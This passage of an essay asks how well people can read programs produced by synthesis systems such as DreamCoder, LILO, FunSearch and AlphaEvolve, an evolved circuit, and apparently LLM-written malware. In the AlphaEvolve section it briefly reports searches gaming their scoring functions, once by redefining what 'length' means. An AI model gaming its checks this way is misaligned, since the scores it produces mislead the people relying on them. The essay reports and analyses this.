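The fragment computes the length of the first list, `A`. `Y` makes the code repeat itself, starting with `w` equal to `A`, and each call to `v` runs the same steps again. If `w` is empty, which `nil?` tests, the result is 0. Otherwise the code drops the first element with `cdr`, calls `v` on the rest and adds 1. For [1 8 2] this gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. The code never uses the value of an element, so [5 5 5] would also give 3. A Lisp programmer would probably recognize the fragment at once, because textbooks define length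 in much the same way.

Another fragment looks much stranger. Here `B` is the second list, and `n` replaces the expression that supplies a position, counting from 0:

```
(car (Y (Y 0 (λ (g h) (if (= h n) nil (cons h (g (+ h 1))))))
        (λ (i j) (if (nil? j) B (cdr (i (cdr j)))))))
```

For position 2, the first line builds the list [0 1]. The second line drops one element of `B` for each member of that list, and `car` takes the first element that remains. If `B` is [0 5 1], the result is 1, the element at position 2. Programmers often look up elements by position, but they would hardly build a list just to count its members. The method makes more sense in DreamCoder's library because DreamCoder had already learned one general function for building lists and another for working through them. A reader could identify the fragment by trying a few positions, even if the code looked unfamiliar.

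In the published DreamCoder figures, learned functions have names such as `length` and `range`. Ellis and colleagues almost certainly chose these names themselves, though they don't say so. They describe no step in which DreamCoder produces English names, and they say that they "inspected the learned library" from a set of drawing tasks and found routines for polygons, circles and spirals.

These names make the programs look more readable than they would be to a newcomer who didn't have them. Another DreamCoder program sorts a list with five function calls, compared with 32 in the original operations. Ellis and colleagues say the short version reads naturally as taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on, which is true for someone who knows that one of the functions finds the nth largest number. Without the names, a reader has to work out what that function does from the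 functions it depends on, including one that finds the maximum and one that filters a list.

A learned function can also have more than one role. From numerical examples of 60 physical laws and identities, DreamCoder learned a general inverse-square formula, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Someone who first saw the formula in the gravitation program might name it `gravity` and mislead readers of the electric force program. `f9` poses the same problem because it could value stock or compute wages. In the physics example, the more abstract name physicists already use, "inverse-square", solves the problem.

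Ellis and colleagues chose which functions to print, and they knew the training tasks. They don't report how many functions they couldn't identify. Their examples show that people can read some learned functions, but not how much of a typical library a newcomer would understand.

### Names from a language model

In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic about DreamCoder's libraries. They say that reading one can require expertise in the subject as well as knowledge of lambda calculus, the notation of the fragments above. In their system, also called LILO, a language model writes programs, Stitch extracts the functions they share, and a language model then names and describes each function.

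For example, Stitch extracted a function called `fn_42`, which matches any of the letters a, e, i, o and u. The model was given this definition, programs that used it, and English descriptions of their tasks, such as "if there is vowel replace that with s". It named the function `vowel_regex` (a regex is a pattern for matching text). The descriptions already contained the word "vowel", which made the job easier than naming a function from code alone. In a prompt printed in the paper's appendix, the same expression is named `vowel_or`. Both names are reasonable, but an exact comparison would count one of them as wrong.

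Grand and colleagues tested whether the names helped the language model use the functions in later searches. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

| Version | Editing text | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a library | 76 | 89 | 32 |
| With a library of numbered functions | 53 | 86 | 21 |
| With names and descriptions added | 63 | 88 | 21 |
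| Full LILO, which adds a systematic search | 77 | 97 | 49 |

The language model did worse on all three kinds of task when functions had numbered names. Grand and colleagues compare the effect to obfuscation, because rewriting the example programs with calls to functions like `fn_42` hid what the programs did. On text editing, they report a loss of 30.6 points between the best runs, while the averages differ by 22.9 points.

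Names and descriptions recovered 9.7 of those points, and 2.3 points on questions about scenes, but made no difference to drawing. On average, the model still solved fewer tasks with the named library than with no library. The full system's higher scores also depended on a systematic search through possible programs, which doesn't need English names. Results varied considerably between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Grand and colleagues added names and descriptions together, so the experiment can't show how much the names alone helped.

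Some of the descriptions were wrong. Two functions draw polygons, but the model gave them names that describe only looping, moving and turning. Its description of one of them, `fn_34`, says that a length doubles when it actually stays constant. Grand and colleagues attribute such errors to the model naming functions one after another and sometimes repeating a statement that was true of an earlier function but false of a later one. Anyone who ran `fn_34` and measured the sides would find the error, but a reader who trusted the description would have no reason to check.

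Specialized tools such as ReLay, a 2026 system for circuit layouts, still use library learning. Other researchers have dropped the separate library. They let a language model revise whole functions, and they keep the versions that score well.

### What mathematicians learned from FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch. The researchers wrote most of each program by hand and left one function for the search to improve. At each step, the system gives the language model some of the better versions so far, and the model writes a new one, which the system runs and scores.

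"Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models" applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. Each point has several coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible with no three on a line. The handwritten part of the program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the permitted point with the highest priority. The search changed only the function that calculates the priorities. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any found before.

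Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning function and noticed that a point's priority depended on whether the same value appeared in matching positions counted from the two ends, which suggested reflections. They simplified the program by hand into an explicit construction of the 512 points that in some respects resembles a known one, the Hill cap. They claim only "a degree of understanding" of the set, but they could now build it without running the program, which is good evidence that they had found a real pattern. Interpretability researchers made a similar check when they rewrote a network's curve-detecting circuit from scratch.

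Reading another program led to new mathematics about admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into larger ones. The program treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers checked the set it had built and found that rotating the values within any group left the set unchanged. They say this discovery significantly extended the range of admissible sets they could construct.

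The readers had considerable help from what people had written. The names `priority`, `solve` and `evaluate` were in the program before the search started, and successive versions had names such as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. The readers therefore knew one kind of intent from the start, the function's role in the program. They had to work out only why the function was so successful, whereas the reader of `f17` has to discover its role too. The language model had learned from a large collection of code, so its additions probably followed many human conventions. The system also favoured shorter programs when it chose which ones to build on.

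### AlphaEvolve's longer programs

AlphaEvolve, a more recent system from Google DeepMind, can evolve much longer programs. People still supply a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system can't change. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that the language model's changes also draw on the logic of earlier programs and on advice from experts. Bérczi (2026) reports experiments in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* where the search could typically change only one function, often called `find_best_certificate`, which had to propose a mathematical object for checking. The function's name and role were clear before the search began.

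Georgiev and colleagues mostly use AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that are themselves searches. Each program gets a fixed amount of time and is scored on the best object it finds. Reading the program can show how it searched but may not explain why the object has the right properties, and the object itself may be more informative.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians for three months as they used the system to run more than 2,300 experiments. An experiment could produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them over 1,000 lines long. The mathematicians usually looked at how the scores changed, at the objects the programs had built and at pictures of those objects instead of reading the programs in full. Summaries written by a language model were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely. Malware analysts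 similarly tend to run a sample before reading much of its code.

This was enough for some participants to publish papers, but it didn't always show why a program had succeeded. One participant couldn't tell whether a good result came from luck or from an interesting new strategy. Another kept an experiment running in the hope that simpler solutions would appear.

Some high scores were also meaningless. In one case, AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluation function by creating a new kind of list for which "length" meant something different. The names of built-in operations are among the few trustworthy beacons in a synthesized program, but if a search can redefine an operation, a reader has to check that its name still has its usual meaning.

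Another way to cope with hard-to-read programs is to pick simpler ones to study. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. For close study, they chose the simplest programs that still predicted well over the best predictors, using a standard measure of how much effort code takes to understand. They treated even these programs as hypotheses about the players and did not claim that they showed how the players actually decide.

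The caution makes sense because these programs use ideas from psychology and game theory. A language model that has learned these ideas can easily write a variable with a psychological name, and the program may predict a player's moves accurately even if nothing in the player's mind corresponds to that variable.

### A circuit that its analysts could not fully explain

Thompson used an evolutionary search, with no language model or human template, to produce a circuit that distinguishes a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes it as the first case of evolution working directly on the settings of a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire. The search loaded each candidate onto a real chip, played it the tones and scored its output. The search could ignore the usual rules of digital design,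 and the circuit it produced had no clock, the regular signal that keeps most digital circuits in step.

Researchers later tried to find out how the finished circuit worked. They first held components at a constant output, and left out of their diagram all those they could hold constant together without affecting the result. A few of the remaining components seemed to have no connection to the rest of the circuit, but the output became less reliable when the researchers held them constant. Like deleting the check from `f9`, this test showed that a part mattered but not what it did. The researchers then noticed that these components lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. Changing the delays of those signals in a simulation caused similar faults, so the components probably helped to adjust the timing.

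The researchers also drew the circuit as ordinary logic gates and divided it into three parts. They could explain how two of these turned brief oscillations in the third into a steady output, but not how the circuit registered the length of a pulse. A pulse of the lower tone lasts 500 microseconds. All the activity they could detect stopped within a tiny fraction of that time, yet the output was correct within 0.2 microseconds of the pulse's end.

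The researchers measured the circuit's power consumption, built a detector for very short signals, simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips. The detector found nothing, and neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version worked like the original. They guessed that an electrical charge built up or drained away slowly somewhere in the chip, but they couldn't confirm it.

In the record of the search, they found the first ancestor that responded to the frequency of the input and compared it with its immediate predecessor, which did not. The two had identical logic diagrams, so the important change must have involved some physical property that the diagrams left out.

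The researchers had the circuit's complete design and could run it as often as they liked, but still couldn't explain its most important step. But they did conclude that the circuit was unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation, because each pulse reset its logic. An engineer deciding whether to use the circuit might care more about that than about a full explanation.

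Most synthesized software should be easier to analyse than this circuit, because a programming language specifies what each operation does. The circuit performed worse on another chip of the same type, whereas `f9` should give the same result on any computer that runs its language correctly. Programs that must find an answer within a time limit are a partial exception, since a faster machine may let them find a better one.

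### False labels in Slopoly

Slopoly is malware that a criminal group used in early 2026 to keep access to a server for more than a week during a ransomware attack. Unlike the other cases, it didn't come from a search for a high score. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* concludes that a language model probably wrote it. The code has plenty of labels, some of them misleading. IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) dates IBM's report to 12 March and names Golo Mühr, a malware reverse engineer, as its author.

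Comments in Slopoly's code call it a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". C2 stands for command and control, and Slopoly does take orders from an attacker's server. Polymorphic malware changes its code to avoid detection. IBM's analysts found that Slopoly can't modify its own code while it runs, but they say the tool that generated it may give each new copy different settings and function names. "Polymorphic" might therefore loosely describe the whole toolkit, but it is wrong about the script that contains the comments. A reader can't detect the error from the wording alone, which is also true of the plausible inventions of LLM decompilers.

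The script also includes an unused function called Jitter. In malware, jitter usually means varying the time between contacts with the server to make the traffic harder to spot. Slopoly reports to its server every 30 seconds and asks for new commands every 50. Someone who listed its abilities from its function names could include jitter, even though the program never uses that function.

Yet IBM's analysts describe the variable names as accurate and treat them as evidence of a malicious purpose. One file can therefore contain both accurate and false labels, so checking a few doesn't justify trusting the rest.

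IBM can't be certain that a language model wrote Slopoly, but the comment is false whoever wrote it. IBM's evidence for a model includes the many comments, the error handling and the exaggerated description, all of which a person could also have written.

### How well the comparison with reverse engineering holds

Experience with binaries suggests that readers recognize familiar algorithms quickly, take longer to understand novel functions, and sometimes believe plausible but false labels. The table compares expectations like these with the six cases.

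| Case | What reverse engineering would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | Readers recognize familiar operations | Researchers identified standard list operations, although one took an unusual form |
| LILO | Missing names hinder readers, and predicted names may be wrong | Numbered functions hindered a language model; names helped on two of three kinds of task, and some descriptions were false |
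| FunSearch | New ideas require close reading | Researchers found new symmetries by reading functions whose role they knew |
| AlphaEvolve | Readers rely on behaviour and skip most of a long program | Mathematicians mainly used scores, results and pictures |
| Thompson's circuit | Knowledge of normal designs helps less with an abnormal one | Analysts explained how it produced a steady output, but not how it measured a pulse |
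| Slopoly | Plausible labels need checking | Variable names were accurate, but a comment was false |

The cases broadly fit the predictions, but they don't test the one about speed, because none of these works reports how long someone took to understand a particular program. They also don't compare accuracy on known algorithms with accuracy on other functions, as Basque and colleagues did for binaries.

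Synthesized programs have some advantages for readers. The greatest is probably that readers have the exact source and can run it freely. They can change one line of a `priority` function, rebuild the set and count its points. Someone reading a stripped binary may first have to work out whether the decompiler's version of that line is correct.

Knowing the objective also helps, but less than one might expect. The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues wrote their own scoring rules and still had to revise them when the search produced programs that exploited loopholes. One of them also discussed adding partial credit, because the original score gave the search too little guidance. Part of the final program may exist because it once earned partial credit, even if it contributes nothing to the result the mathematician wanted.

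A record of the search can show when a part of the program first appeared and whether the score then rose. AlphaEvolve's interface displays the ancestry of its programs as a tree, which helps people investigate promising branches. Reverse engineers seldom have such a record for a commercial binary. But unlike programmers' notes, which may explain why they made a change, the score shows only whether the change helped.

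The disadvantages are harder to measure, because most of the successful readings relied on human structure. FunSearch's readers had a handwritten template and meaningful names. DreamCoder's functions often matched operations that programmers already knew, and the people reading them had designed the system. Thompson's circuit had neither a template nor a conventional design, and experts found it much harder to analyze. Part of that difficulty came from the circuit's dependence on the physics of one chip, so we can't tell how much came from the lack of a designer.

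Having the exact source and being able to test it freely probably make up for the missing names when a function is short and its role is known. None of these cases shows that a person can understand the whole of a program of 1,000 lines or more.

Studies of people reading synthesized programs seem to be very rare. Of the works described here, only the one by Bäuerle and colleagues studied readers, and it recorded how 11 people worked but didn't test what they understood. The other accounts come mostly from researchers describing their own experiments. Researchers have more reason to publish a program that taught them something than one they couldn't follow, so the published cases probably make synthesized code look easier to read than it usually is.
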